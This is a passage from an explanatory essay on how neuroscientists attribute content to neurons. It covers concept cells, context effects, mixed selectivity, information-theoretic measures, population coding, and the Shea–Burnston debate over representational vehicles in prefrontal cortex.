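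The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has defended a more modest view, called localist coding, in which a cell can stand for one person even if many other cells stand for the same person and similar people make it fire somewhat. This view allows for five million Aniston cells, and for a Winfrey cell that responds weakly to Goldberg. Some of the evidence that single cells respond strongly to two people is also weaker than it looks. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two people or objects, but six of those were multi-units, which may have combined signals from two neurons that each responded to only one.

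The localist still needs a reason to say that the cell stands for one particular person. The natural choice is whoever makes it fire most, but researchers can compare only the people they tested. If a cell has dozens of untested triggers, one of them may drive it harder than Winfrey does. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, objects that the idea's modern defenders, including Bowers, rely too much on the fact that it is biologically possible. The recordings leave localist coding possible for some cells, but confirming it for any of them would take far more stimuli than a patient can see in one session.

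### Does the response change with context?

Neurons in the hippocampus of rodents and monkeys often change their responses when the environment or the task changes. If concept cells did the same, an "Aniston cell" might represent Aniston only in a particular setting.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with stories. They chose two people, or in some sessions two places, whose pictures had already triggered responses. Each patient learned and retold four stories, two about each person or place, 10 to 15 times. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls and meets the actor Jackie Chan.

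Of 737 units from nine patients, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories about its preferred person. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 during the patients' retelling of the stories, and none of the 22 differed between stories. None of the other 704 units responded differently to the two stories as the patients learned them. A decoder that used all the units identified the person correctly 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where chance was 50% for both. Further tests found positive evidence that the responses to the two stories were equivalent in at least 95% of cases.

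The patients retold the stories correctly, so something in their brains must have distinguished one story from another. Rey and colleagues suggest that one group of cells responds to the person and another to the place, and that both groups are active when a patient remembers a meeting. If each cell responds to very few things, recordings would seldom include the cells for the Iguazu waterfalls.

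*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) used the question a patient had to answer as the context. The patient read a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", saw two of four pictures one after the other, and chose the one that fitted the question better. Of 3,109 neurons from 16 patients, 597 varied their firing with the picture and 200 with the question, including 73 that varied with both. In 50 neurons, the response to the picture depended on the question, compared with about three expected by chance. One of these fired to a picture of a train only when the patient had to say which image was brighter. Altogether, 735 neurons varied with the picture, the question or their combination, and 105 of these (14%) had linear or nonlinear mixed selectivity.

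These numbers support Bausch and colleagues' conclusion that mostly separate groups of neurons respond to the picture and the question. The separation is less clear in the hippocampus, where 21% of the neurons that varied with the picture also varied with the question, compared with 7% of the rest. The 21% is also much higher than the 3% that Rey and colleagues found. This may be partly because a question changes what the patient must do with a picture, whereas a story only provides a setting. Bausch and colleagues also had 300 trials per session, about five times as many as in the story experiment, so they could detect smaller effects. Neither group required cells to respond to several pictures or names of the same thing, so some may not have been concept cells.

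Other work suggests that a change of task can matter more. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that neurons can change what they represent between spatial and memory tasks. In the story experiment, 31 of the 33 units preferred the same person or place when the patients only looked at pictures, but neither task involved navigation.

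### What would count as a misfire?

If a cell responds the same way from story to story, this suggests that its content relates to the person rather than the setting. At least four contents are consistent with this, and each implies a different kind of error.

| What the Aniston cell represents | It misfires if it fires when |
|---|---|
| Aniston, as present | neither she nor a picture or name of her is present |
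| The patient's concept of Aniston | the patient isn't thinking of her |
| A cluster of associated people and things | nothing in the cluster is present or in mind |
| An index to memories that involve Aniston | it helps to retrieve memories of something else |

One unit reported in 2005 provides a natural test of the first two. It fired to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to the printed words "Sydney Opera", and to pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. Firing to the temple was an error if the unit represented the building in view, but correct if it represented the patient's concept, because the patient had the Opera House in mind. Quian Quiroga and colleagues in effect chose the second interpretation by counting the two buildings as one landmark. A resemblance between the buildings wouldn't explain the response to the words. However, this was a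 multi-unit, so different neurons may have responded to the buildings and to the words.

Memory creates a bigger problem for the first option. In *Internally Generated Reactivation of Single Neurons in Human Hippocampus During Free Recall*, Gelbard-Sagiv, Mukamel and colleagues (2008) found that neurons became active again when patients remembered things without a cue. When patients retold the stories about Diego Topa, an Argentinian television host, a unit that preferred him began to fire more before they said his name. If the unit represented Topa as present, it was wrong every time this happened, even though the patient's memory was working properly.

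Someone who thinks the cell represents the person could reply that it refers to him without implying that he is there, much as a name does. The name "Diego Topa" isn't true or false by itself, though a sentence containing it can be. On this view, the cell's firing could be mistaken only as part of a larger state, such as one that represents Topa as the person in the picture. This fits the recall data, but it means researchers can't identify a misfire from one cell and one stimulus.

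The name "concept cell" is ambiguous, since it could mean a cell that is part of a concept or a cell that represents one. A patient's concept of Jennifer Aniston is itself a representation of her. If the cell's firing is part of that concept, it helps represent Aniston, not the concept. The cell would represent the concept only if its firing was about the patient's own thoughts, and the recordings can be explained without assuming that.

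The response to Kudrow is an error if the cell represents Aniston as present, but not if it represents the patient's concept of Aniston and the picture of Kudrow made the patient think of her. We can't tell which is the case from the firing alone. If the cell represents a cluster that includes both actresses, the response is correct whether or not the patient thought of Aniston. But the cluster interpretation explains the cell's failure to fire at pictures of Aniston with Pitt no better than the other two do, since those pictures showed a member of the cluster. It also risks making errors impossible, because almost anything has some connection with a famous actress. To avoid this, a researcher could use De Falco and colleagues' association scores to define the cluster before the recording, and count a response to anything outside it as an error.

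The cell could instead act as an index, holding few details itself but helping to retrieve them from elsewhere when it fires. Rey, Gori and colleagues propose something close to this in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*. They argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend to lack sensory detail, and that a full memory combines their activity with details represented in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

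Such an index could point to everything the patient remembers about a person or to one particular episode. The story experiment favours the first, since a neuron that indexed one story shouldn't have fired during the other. But *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* reports a signal that looks more like the second. In that experiment, a few unusually strong neuronal responses appeared in the hippocampus when patients saw certain items again. These responses occurred only for items that the patients later remembered and that had raised the same neuron's firing at the first viewing. A lasting preference for the item wouldn't explain why forgotten items didn't produce them.

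To test whether a cell serves as an index, researchers would need to find out whether its firing affects what the patient remembers. Bausch and colleagues found that firing in picture neurons of the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus, predicted firing in the hippocampus's question neurons about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern emerged during the experiment and lasted after it ended. It is suggestive, but it was statistically significant in only three of six sessions, from two patients. The University of Bonn (2026) says the next step is to find out whether disrupting the interaction between these neurons prevents a person from retrieving the right memory.

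### Invariance and mixing

A cell that responds equally to Aniston's photograph, written name and spoken name has pure selectivity, because its response depends on the person and not the format. Most of the 51 invariant units from 2005 don't meet this standard, since at most eight responded to a written name. A unit that fires to Aniston's pictures but not to her name has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because the effect of the person depends on the format.

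Associations between people make it even harder to tell a mixed cell from an invariant one. A cell that responds to Aniston and Kudrow is mixed if each actress's presence is a separate variable, but it could be invariant if the variable is membership in the cast of *Friends*. This cell differs from one that responds to red, a rule and a reward because researchers can measure the connection between the two actresses without recording from the cell, then use it to predict how the cell will respond to a third member of the cast. A single variable explains the responses if the prediction succeeds, but the cell is mixed if it does not respond to the rest of the cast and fires to an unrelated landmark.

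Nobody knows whether the 50 to 150 things that Waydo and colleagues think each cell responds to are typically related. De Falco and colleagues' findings suggest that many of them are, but cover only responses found in short sessions. In a half-hour recording, a cell with 20 triggers connected to *Friends* and 80 from unrelated parts of the patient's life could easily look like an Aniston cell.

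## How do neuroscientists decide what a neuron represents?

According to *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, a neuron represents a variable "in first approximation" if its firing rate varies systematically with that variable. A mixed-selective cell represents several variables under this rule, but researchers have often picked the one that explains the most variation in its firing rate, a habit Burnston describes.

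### Naming a cell after one variable

In *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, for example, researchers recorded neuronal responses during choices between juices with different action costs. They regressed each response on each candidate variable, such as the value of the juice on offer or the value of the chosen option. Each regression gave an R², the fraction of the variation in firing that the variable explains. They then assigned the response to the variable with the largest R², although more than one variable could explain the same response.

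*The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* describes a version that labels whole cells. For each variable, the researchers add up the R² values from different periods of the trial, counting a value as negative if firing falls as the variable rises. They label the cell with the variable whose total is furthest from zero. If a cell fires more as a variable rises early in the trial but less as it rises later, the values may cancel out, and the cell may get a different label or none.

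The invented cells from the first section show other ways this method can fail. Suppose again that A is the colour of a stimulus, B is the rule, and all four conditions are equally frequent. In the linear mixed cell, colour explains 80% of the variation and the rule explains 20%, so this method would call it a colour cell. In the nonlinear cell, which fires fast only if A and B are both 1, colour, the rule and their interaction each explain a third, so the cell's name would depend on noise. An XOR cell fires fast if exactly one of A and B is 1. Neither variable explains any of the variation by itself, so the method would give the cell no name, even though the two variables together completely determine its firing.

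Similar problems arise in real recordings. *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* reports that about 13% of units in two frontal areas varied with value in a way that a linear regression missed, for example by responding only to one particular value. *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation* describes recordings from the marmoset hippocampus, analyzed with models that allowed several variables per cell. Of the 174 cells that varied with at least one variable, 162 varied with more than one. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* shows that the strength and even the sign of a unit's response to a variable could change within a trial, which a single label would hide.

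The older practice does not always lead to wrong conclusions. The laminar study also used LASSO, a regression method that can keep several variables for one cell. As its title indicates, the circuit's organisation across the layers of the cortex did not depend on the choice of scheme. So naming cells after one variable may do little harm when researchers want to know where in the cortex a variable matters, but it is a poor guide to what a particular mixed cell represents.

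### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Pohl and colleagues propose four measures of how a response relates to a feature: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. The first three have formulas, in which s is the feature of interest, n is any other feature, and r is the neural response. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s in bits, and I(s; r) is the mutual information between s and r. A vertical bar means "given", so H(r | s) is the uncertainty about the response that remains when s is fixed.

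Sensitivity to s = I(s; r) / H(s)

Specificity to s = I(s; r) / H(r)

Invariance to n = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

All three measures range from 0 to 1. High sensitivity means an observer can infer the feature from the response. High specificity means an observer can infer the response from the feature, so little else affects the response. High invariance means n makes no further difference to the response when s is fixed.

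The nonlinear cell from the first section is an AND cell. It fires fast in a quarter of trials, so H(r) is about 0.81 bits. The response is certain when A is 0, but depends on B when A is 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty, H(r | A), is therefore 0.5 bits, and I(A; r) is 0.81 − 0.5, the 0.31 bits given earlier. Since H(A) is 1 bit, the cell's sensitivity to A is 0.31, and its specificity to A is 0.31/0.81, or 0.38. Its specificity to the pair (A, B) is 1, because the pair determines the response. Its invariance to B is 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0, because B accounts for all the uncertainty that remains when A is fixed.

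The XOR cell fires fast in half the trials whatever the value of A, so its sensitivity to A is 0. But if we know B, we can work out A exactly from the response. Pohl and colleagues therefore also define a conditional sensitivity, I(s; r | n) / H(s | n), which is 1 for this cell. The table compares the two cells with the pure and linear ones.

| Cell | Sensitivity to A | Sensitivity to A, given B | Specificity to A | Specificity to the pair | Invariance to B, given A |
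|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear mixed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(For a noiseless pure cell, the formula for invariance gives 0/0. The value is 1 if the cell has any noise, provided B doesn't affect the noise.)

The table shows why Pohl and colleagues consider a mixed-selective response specific only to a combination of features. Every mixed cell has a specificity below 1 for A alone and 1 for the pair. They conclude that an XOR cell represents the XOR of the two variables, not either variable itself, because its sensitivity and specificity to the XOR are both 1. By the same reasoning, the AND cell represents the conjunction of A and B.

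The conclusion depends on how the terms are defined. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, calls a response specific to one feature with respect to another if it still varies with the first feature when the second is held fixed. By that definition, the XOR cell is specific to A with respect to B.

The linear cell is harder to interpret. It is specific only to the pair, but its sensitivity to each variable is 1, so it could represent a single mixed feature or two separate ones. Pohl and colleagues argue in supplementary material that a response representing two features must have two aspects, one for each. For example, the overall activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex depends on a pattern's contrast, while their activity relative to their individual tuning carries information about its orientation. The linear cell's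 four rates also provide two aspects. A rate above 12 indicates A, and a rate of 10 or 20 rather than 5 or 15 indicates B. But the brain would have to use both distinctions, and a downstream cell with a single threshold could not separate 10 and 20 from 5 and 15. The AND and XOR cells have only two rates each, so neither has a second aspect that could represent a second feature.

### What encoding models, decoding models and interventions establish

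An encoding model predicts a neuron's response from features of the stimulus or task. If it predicts well, the response is specific to those features. Researchers can also use it to find out how the neuron combines them. *Encoding of 2D Self-Centered Plans and World-Centered Positions* compared four models of neurons in the rat's frontal orienting field. In the first, firing depended only on the direction of the rat's next movement, and in the second, only on its current position. The third added the effects of direction and position (linear mixing), and the fourth multiplied them (nonlinear mixing).

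A decoding model, or decoder, predicts a feature from neural activity, and its accuracy measures the population's sensitivity to that feature. If the decoder is always right, the sensitivity is 1. If it performs at chance, this only suggests that the sensitivity is 0, because a different decoder might do better. Decoders and encoding models both give lower bounds, since a model that is too simple for the true relationship misses some of the information. So a researcher who decodes colour more accurately than the rule can't conclude that the population is more sensitive to colour, because the decoder may just have been a worse fit for the rule.

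Researchers also cannot tell from sensitivity where the brain represents something. Information about a stimulus cannot increase as it passes along a causal chain, so early visual areas carry at least as much information about an object's category as the later areas they feed. With a sophisticated enough decoder, researchers can read the category from the early areas. Pohl and colleagues say that the later areas differ in being more specific to the category and invariant to details such as the object's orientation.

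Models of recorded data can't establish functionality, the fourth measure, because a response and a behaviour may be related only through a common cause. Experimenters therefore try to change the response directly while keeping the stimulus and task the same. In an example cited by Pohl and colleagues, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons that preferred a certain direction of motion, and this biased reports of the perceived motion towards that direction.

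Interventions on the orbitofrontal cortex show how hard it is to infer a neuron's function from its tuning. Researchers had found cells there whose firing varied with the value of an offer, the chosen juice or the chosen value. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reported that weak stimulation in monkeys disrupted the comparison of values without altering the values of the offers. But *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* reached a different conclusion about rats, whose orbitofrontal units varied with several correlated kinds of value. The species and tasks differed, so both could be right. Either way, knowing which values the cells varied with was not enough to tell what the area did with them.

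Mixed selectivity makes interventions harder to interpret. If stimulating a linear mixed cell made an animal more likely to report red, that would show that the cell affects judgements of colour. The same stimulation might also affect how the animal applies the rule, so the experimenter would need to test both. Stimulating an AND cell might have an effect only in combination with other inputs. An intervention can show that a response matters for some behaviour, but the behaviours the experimenter measures limit which claims about the cell's content the experiment can support.

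### What researchers count as representing

*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey that tested how researchers apply the word "representation". Favela and Machery recruited participants by email and online advertisements, and 736 people completed the survey. The analysis covered neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who passed several checks.

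The participants read four short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity responded to pictures of things such as faces and houses. They rated six statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three of the statements were that the activity represented the stimulus, that it was about the stimulus, and that it identified the stimulus. The other three were that the activity responded to the stimulus, that it processed the stimulus, and that it carried information about the stimulus.

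In the first study, some participants read about a single neuron and others about a whole brain area, but this made very little difference to their answers. In the second, the area responded either to faces alone or to both faces and houses. Psychologists were more willing to say that it represented its stimulus if it responded only to faces, but the difference among neuroscientists was smaller and not statistically significant. In the third, telling some participants that the area was part of a larger network involved in recognising faces had no detectable effect on whether they described it as representing faces. In the fourth, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, though philosophers were less reluctant.

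A very large majority in all three fields agreed that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged whether a particular response represented its stimulus, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps. They were more comfortable saying that the activity responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it.

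Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be imprecise, and take no position on whether scientists should reform or abandon it. In a commentary, Richmond (2023) reads them as arguing that the concept has no legitimate role because it doesn't clearly separate representations from other brain activity. He considers that conclusion premature and questions the assumption about scientific concepts that it rests on. The survey tested reactions to brief descriptions, and researchers may judge differently when they have years of evidence about a particular area.

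The findings still pose a problem for Pohl and colleagues' view that neuroscientists implicitly agree about what is characteristic of representation. They cite the survey as evidence of uncertainty and offer their framework as a way to make the agreement explicit. But two of the framework's measures, specificity and functionality, resemble what Favela and Machery varied in the second and third studies, and neither clearly changed whether neuroscientists spoke of representation. The second study is the most relevant to mixed cells because it involved an area that responds to both faces and houses, a simple case of a response with two unrelated causes.

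### One content or a profile of evidence?

The four measures don't combine into a single score. Pohl and colleagues don't claim that any particular set of values is stronger evidence than another, and they say the framework is not designed to answer philosophical questions about what a representation is. They think strong evidence comes only from combining many studies. The earlier paper on uncertainty similarly describes the criteria as "graded rather than all-or-none".

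Research on number in the parietal cortex shows that several kinds of evidence can still leave it unclear what neurons represent. Neurons there carry information about how many items an animal sees, and temporarily inactivating them with drugs stopped monkeys from responding to number. Some responses were the same for visual and auditory presentations, which suggests that they represent number itself. But in one study of people, the number that part of the area responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. Pohl and colleagues think the area may represent a mixture of number and size, except perhaps when the task requires attention to number.

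The results also depend on how often each condition occurs. If B is 1 in 90% of trials instead of half, the XOR cell's sensitivity to A rises from 0 to 0.53, even though the cell hasn't changed. Leaving out a relevant feature can also distort the measures.

Even with ideal data, the first three measures would not settle which of several features a neuron represents. Any noiseless cell scores perfectly for a feature defined as whatever combination of conditions produces its response. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the XOR of two cues is a plausible candidate for what a neuron represents because it corresponded to the direction of the reward, which the mice needed to know. For a prefrontal cell that responds irregularly to 24 conditions, a feature defined this way might be a long list of conditions with no use outside the analysis. To rule out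 such lists, researchers need evidence about what the brain does with the response, or an independent limit on which features count.

The measures also can't distinguish features that always occur together. *Locating representations in the brain* gives the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of having a heart and having a kidney. If every animal with one has the other, a response has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, but thinking of an animal as having a heart is different from thinking of it as having a kidney.

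The measures are also averages over many trials, so they don't show which responses are errors. Pohl and colleagues address this by asking what value a response represents on a single trial. Suppose someone sees a line tilted 30 degrees and reports 25. The neural response may have misrepresented the line as tilted 25 degrees, or it may have represented 30 and the error arose later. To tell which happened, a researcher needs to know how the rest of the brain interprets the response.

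## Does the single neuron or the population carry the content?

The measures in the previous section apply to one neuron or to a whole population, and a population can score highly for a variable even if none of its cells does. Neuroscientists have traditionally followed the neuron doctrine, which says that single neurons are both the structural and the functional units of the nervous system. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) describes how this led researchers to look for the feature that best activates each neuron, and to expect any population to divide into groups of specialised cells. Researchers learned a great deal about early visual areas this way, but the approach worked less well elsewhere. In the motor cortex, for example, neurons are tuned both to high-level properties of a movement, such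 as its trajectory, and to low-level ones, such as muscle force. The population doctrine, which holds that groups of neurons are the basic units of representation and computation, has gained support as researchers have learned to record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once.

Barack and Krakauer (2021) draw a similar contrast in *Two views on the cognitive brain*. The "Sherringtonian" view (after the physiologist Charles Sherrington) explains cognition by the signals passed between specific, connected neurons. The "Hopfieldian" view (after the physicist John Hopfield) explains it by the movement of population activity through representational spaces, with less emphasis on the particular neurons and their connections. Barack and Krakauer think the Sherringtonian view is limited in how it can explain cognition. But a population moves through its state space only because its cells signal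 to each other, so the two views may be compatible. Barack and Krakauer later took part in a CCN conference debate, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023).

### Two cells and two variables

In Hacohen and Vishne's example from the first section, n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y, where negative values mean a cell fires below its baseline rate. The sum of the cells' activities gives X and the difference gives Y, but each cell by itself leaves out part of this information.

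| X | Y | n₁ | n₂ | n₁ + n₂ | n₁ − n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The first cell's activity is the same in the first two rows, although X and Y have swapped values. The second cell's activity is the same in the first and third rows.

Hacohen and Vishne conclude that neither cell tracks X or Y in isolation. This seems too strong, because they also say that a neuron tracks a feature if its firing rate is systematically related to that feature. If X and Y vary independently, both cells fire more, on average, when X is higher. For example, if X and Y are each equally likely to be 0 or 4, each cell carries half a bit about each variable, while the pair carries the full 1 bit about each and so determines both.

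Suppose that X, the sum of the two cells' activity in the example, is 6 and Y, the difference, is 2. If noise raises the activity of both cells by 1, the sum becomes 8 and the difference stays at 2, so the population is wrong about X and right about Y. If noise raises only the first cell's activity by 1, the sum becomes 7 and the difference 3, so the population is wrong about both. An error about X alone therefore requires both cells to change by the same amount. Hacohen and Vishne note that when coding dimensions are at right angles, a population can misrepresent one feature while representing the others correctly.

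Someone who prefers to assign contents to single cells could reply that the first cell represents the average of X and Y, and the second represents half their difference, since each cell gives its own quantity exactly. This would be reasonable if X and Y were the brightness of two lamps, because an animal might need to know the average brightness. It is less plausible if X is an object's colour and Y is its direction of motion.

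### Moving, coloured dots

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two macaques, A and F, red and green dots for 750 milliseconds. Some of the dots moved left or right together while the others moved randomly. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the more common colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The mixture of colours and the strength of the motion varied independently from trial to trial, so the same dots could require opposite answers depending on the cue.

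The researchers analysed 388 single units and 1,014 multi-units from in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in eye movements. They recorded most of the units in separate sessions, so they combined them into one population afterwards. A typical unit's firing varied with several of four variables: motion, colour, context and the monkey's choice. A few units varied with only one, but these lay at the end of a continuous range and did not form a separate group.

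Mante and colleagues then looked for a direction in state space for each variable. They found the 12 directions that captured the most variation in the population's activity, then used regression to find the combination of these that best matched each variable. Hacohen and Vishne describe the resulting axes for motion, colour and choice as roughly orthogonal, but the last step of the analysis makes them orthogonal, so their angles are not evidence about the brain. The activity patterns before this step are more informative. Motion and choice had clearly different patterns across the units. Colour and choice did too in monkey A, but in monkey F their patterns were too similar to separate.

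As a monkey watched the dots, the population's activity moved gradually along the choice axis towards the answer it would give. The activity also curved away from that axis along the motion and colour axes, and stronger motion or colour produced a wider curve. The irrelevant property affected the activity nearly as much as the relevant one. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed the activity further along the motion axis than moderate motion that it was supposed to judge, yet only the moderate motion had much influence on its answer. So the brain can't have ignored motion simply by filtering it out before it reached the prefrontal cortex. The same was true of colour in monkey A, but the results in monkey F were ambiguous.

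To find out how else a brain could ignore a signal, the researchers trained an artificial network, whose units fed back to one another, on a similar task. In each context, the network developed a line of stable states along the choice axis. Without input, its activity stays where it is on the line, so its position can store the evidence so far. A pulse of motion or colour pushes the activity off the line, and it then drifts back along a path that depends on the context.

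As an invented example, suppose a pulse of motion moves the activity from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the first coordinate is position along the choice axis and the second is position along the motion axis. In the motion context, the activity might drift back to the line at (2, 0), which brings it closer to a choice. In the colour context, it might drift back to (0, 0), which undoes the effect of the pulse. Each path is at right angles to what Mante and colleagues call a selection vector, which here is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. The final position on the line is the dot product of the selection vector and the pulse, which is 2 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context.

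In the network, the motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input, but in the monkeys they seemed to fade before the dots disappeared. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalysed the recordings with a method that allowed each variable more than one direction. Every variable needed at least two directions, and in monkey A at least three. The signals for motion and colour first grew along one direction and then turned towards others, so a readout fixed on the first direction would have lost them while the population still carried the information. Colour in monkey F was again an exception and showed no obvious rotation. Individual neurons contributed to the early and late directions in varying proportions, so these directions did not belong to separate groups of cells.

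The reanalysis also gives an example of apparent misrepresentation by a population. When monkey A answered incorrectly on trials with the weakest stimuli, the decoded stimulus was, on average, the opposite of the one on the screen. Aoi and colleagues suggest that the monkey had misperceived the dots. The context was still decodable on most of these trials, so the monkey probably hadn't confused the two tasks. Misrepresenting the motion but not the context is the same kind of partial error as that of the two cells whose activity both rose by 1.

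### Shea's vehicles and Burnston's objection

Cognitive scientists often explain how a system performs a task by positing internal entities that stand for other things. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes these as "localized somewhere" within the system. Shea (2018) develops an account of this kind in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, where he holds that representation arises when a system uses an algorithm to perform a task. The vehicles of representation are internal states that correlate with relevant features of the environment or share their structure, and the causal steps between the vehicles correspond to the steps of the algorithm. Many algorithms could produce the same behaviour, so Shea thinks we need to look at the vehicles and the steps between them to find out which one the system uses.

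Shea applies this account to the dots experiment. According to Burnston, Shea identifies one vehicle that represents the context and another that varies along two dimensions, one for motion and one for colour. The system converts these inputs into a one-dimensional state that drives the choice. Shea supports this by noting that the irrelevant property had little effect on the monkey's choice.

Burnston calls this kind of view "algorithmic homuncularism". He takes it to claim that each content in the algorithm has its own vehicle, distinct in place and function from the others, and that each step of the algorithm corresponds to a causal relation between such vehicles. He argues that mixed populations satisfy neither condition. Nearly every cell responds to several variables, so no group of cells carries only motion. Shea could count motion and colour as two vehicles instead of one, or count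 motion, colour and context as a single vehicle with three dimensions, and Burnston asks how we could tell which is right. He also argues that there is no stage at which the population has one of the contents without the others, because every point in state space has a position on all the axes at once.

Shea responds to the problem of counting vehicles by arguing that lumping the context and the inputs together would explain less, because it would hide how the system performs the task. Burnston replies that this shows only that describing the population in stages is useful. The population's activity might fit the steps of an algorithm even if it doesn't contain a separate part for each step.

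His second example comes from the orbitofrontal cortex. On one model, some cells represent the options and their values, and other cells use these signals to compute the value of the chosen option. Hunt and colleagues found that the relation between cells' firing and the chosen value disappeared once they controlled for how quickly the population's overall electrical activity rose. This activity rose faster on trials with valuable options, so the signal for chosen value may have been a by-product. In a study by Rich and Wallis, the population's activity alternated between representing the values of the two available options, switching more often when the values were close and when the monkey took longer to decide. Burnston concludes that the whole population evolves towards a choice, without a separate comparison stage.

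The alternation may support Shea more than Burnston allows. If the population reflects the value of one option and then the other, its content changes over time, as it would if the monkey were considering the options in turn. Hunt and colleagues' finding is also limited, because signals for the values of particular options did not disappear in the same way.

Burnston still holds that these populations represent something. He proposes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changes in each content affect its dynamics in a distinct way, and if these effects enable it to perform its task. On this account, the vehicles can overlap completely in space. Motion, colour and context all meet both conditions in monkey A, because each affects the population's activity differently and the monkey needs all three to choose correctly.

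Even if the dynamics explain the choice, we still need contents to explain why those dynamics are useful to the monkey. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) say that a description of the brain as a dynamical system should be able to account for everything it does, but that the concept of representation can help us understand the function of the dynamics. In this experiment, the dynamics explain how the population's activity changes after a pulse of motion. To explain why that change helps the monkey earn a reward, we also have to mention the dots.

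### Can a direction be a vehicle?

Much of Shea's view would still hold if its vehicles were directions in state space. A population's position along a direction can be a physical state, although the direction itself is a mathematical object. In the example with two cells, their total activity gives the position along (1, 1), and it is as physical as the activity of either cell. Similarly, the weights of two children on a seesaw determine both a sum and a difference, which have separate effects. If the children sit equally far from the pivot, the load on it depends on the sum, while the tendency to tip depends on the difference.

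On this interpretation, motion and colour can have different vehicles even if they share all their cells. Movement along the motion axis can also lead to movement along the choice axis, which is the kind of step that Shea's account requires. It no longer matters much whether we count one input vehicle with two dimensions or two with one dimension each, since both descriptions pick out the same directions and effects. Burnston could accept most of this, because he also identifies vehicles by their effects on the dynamics, but he would still deny that the steps must match those of a particular algorithm.

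His objection about time is weaker against this version. The population always has some position on the choice axis, but a position near the middle could mean that the monkey hasn't chosen yet. Aoi and colleagues could decode the motion within about 150 milliseconds and the colour within about 200, but needed 300 to 350 milliseconds to identify the choice with 95% accuracy. So the evidence was available before the choice was clear, even though the signals overlapped. The order is easier to see in other tasks. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a study of the primate prefrontal cortex, reports that neurons fired in a sequence that reflected the order of events in the task.

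A more serious difficulty is that directions are too easy to find. The state space of a 1,402-unit recording has unlimited directions, and some will correlate with a variable that the brain never uses. A direction can count as a vehicle only if the position along it affects what the system does next.

The directions that regression finds don't always meet this condition. Mante and colleagues checked their method on the artificial network, where they knew the true directions from the connections between units. When motion was irrelevant, regression recovered the direction along which the motion input entered the network. When motion was relevant, the estimate pointed mainly along the line of stable states, because the network was converting motion into a choice. The researchers could correct for this by removing the part of the estimate along the choice axis. In the monkeys, they had to infer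 the directions from activity alone.

A variable also doesn't always have a single direction. The signals for motion and colour rotate, so their vehicles would have to be whole planes, or directions that change during the trial. A separate problem is that monkey F could do the colour task even though its patterns for colour and choice were hard to tell apart. Either colour had a vehicle that the recordings failed to isolate, or this monkey's prefrontal cortex received evidence about colour in a form that already resembled a choice. The same content could therefore have its own vehicle in one animal and not in another.

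Even well-defined directions may not reveal the algorithm. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to the responses of monkeys' prefrontal populations and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. Context changed how the neurons affected each other in one mechanism and slightly changed the inputs they received in the other. We therefore can't yet tell from Shea's account which steps the vehicles in this population go through, though he can say that the brain uses only one of these mechanisms and that better experiments could identify it.

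### What single cells contribute

*Heterogeneous medial prefrontal cortex ensembles exhibit reproducible internal temporal dynamics* (Brain/MINDS, 2026) reports that in mice making visual choices, population activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed a similar path from trial to trial, even though individual neurons varied widely in their responses. But synapses connect cells, so a population's position along a direction can affect the rest of the brain only through the spikes of particular neurons. Vaccari and colleagues similarly call individual neurons the computational components of networks.

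If a researcher stimulates only the first cell in Hacohen and Vishne's example, the population's positions for both X and Y change. To change only X, the researcher would have to stimulate both cells by the same amount.

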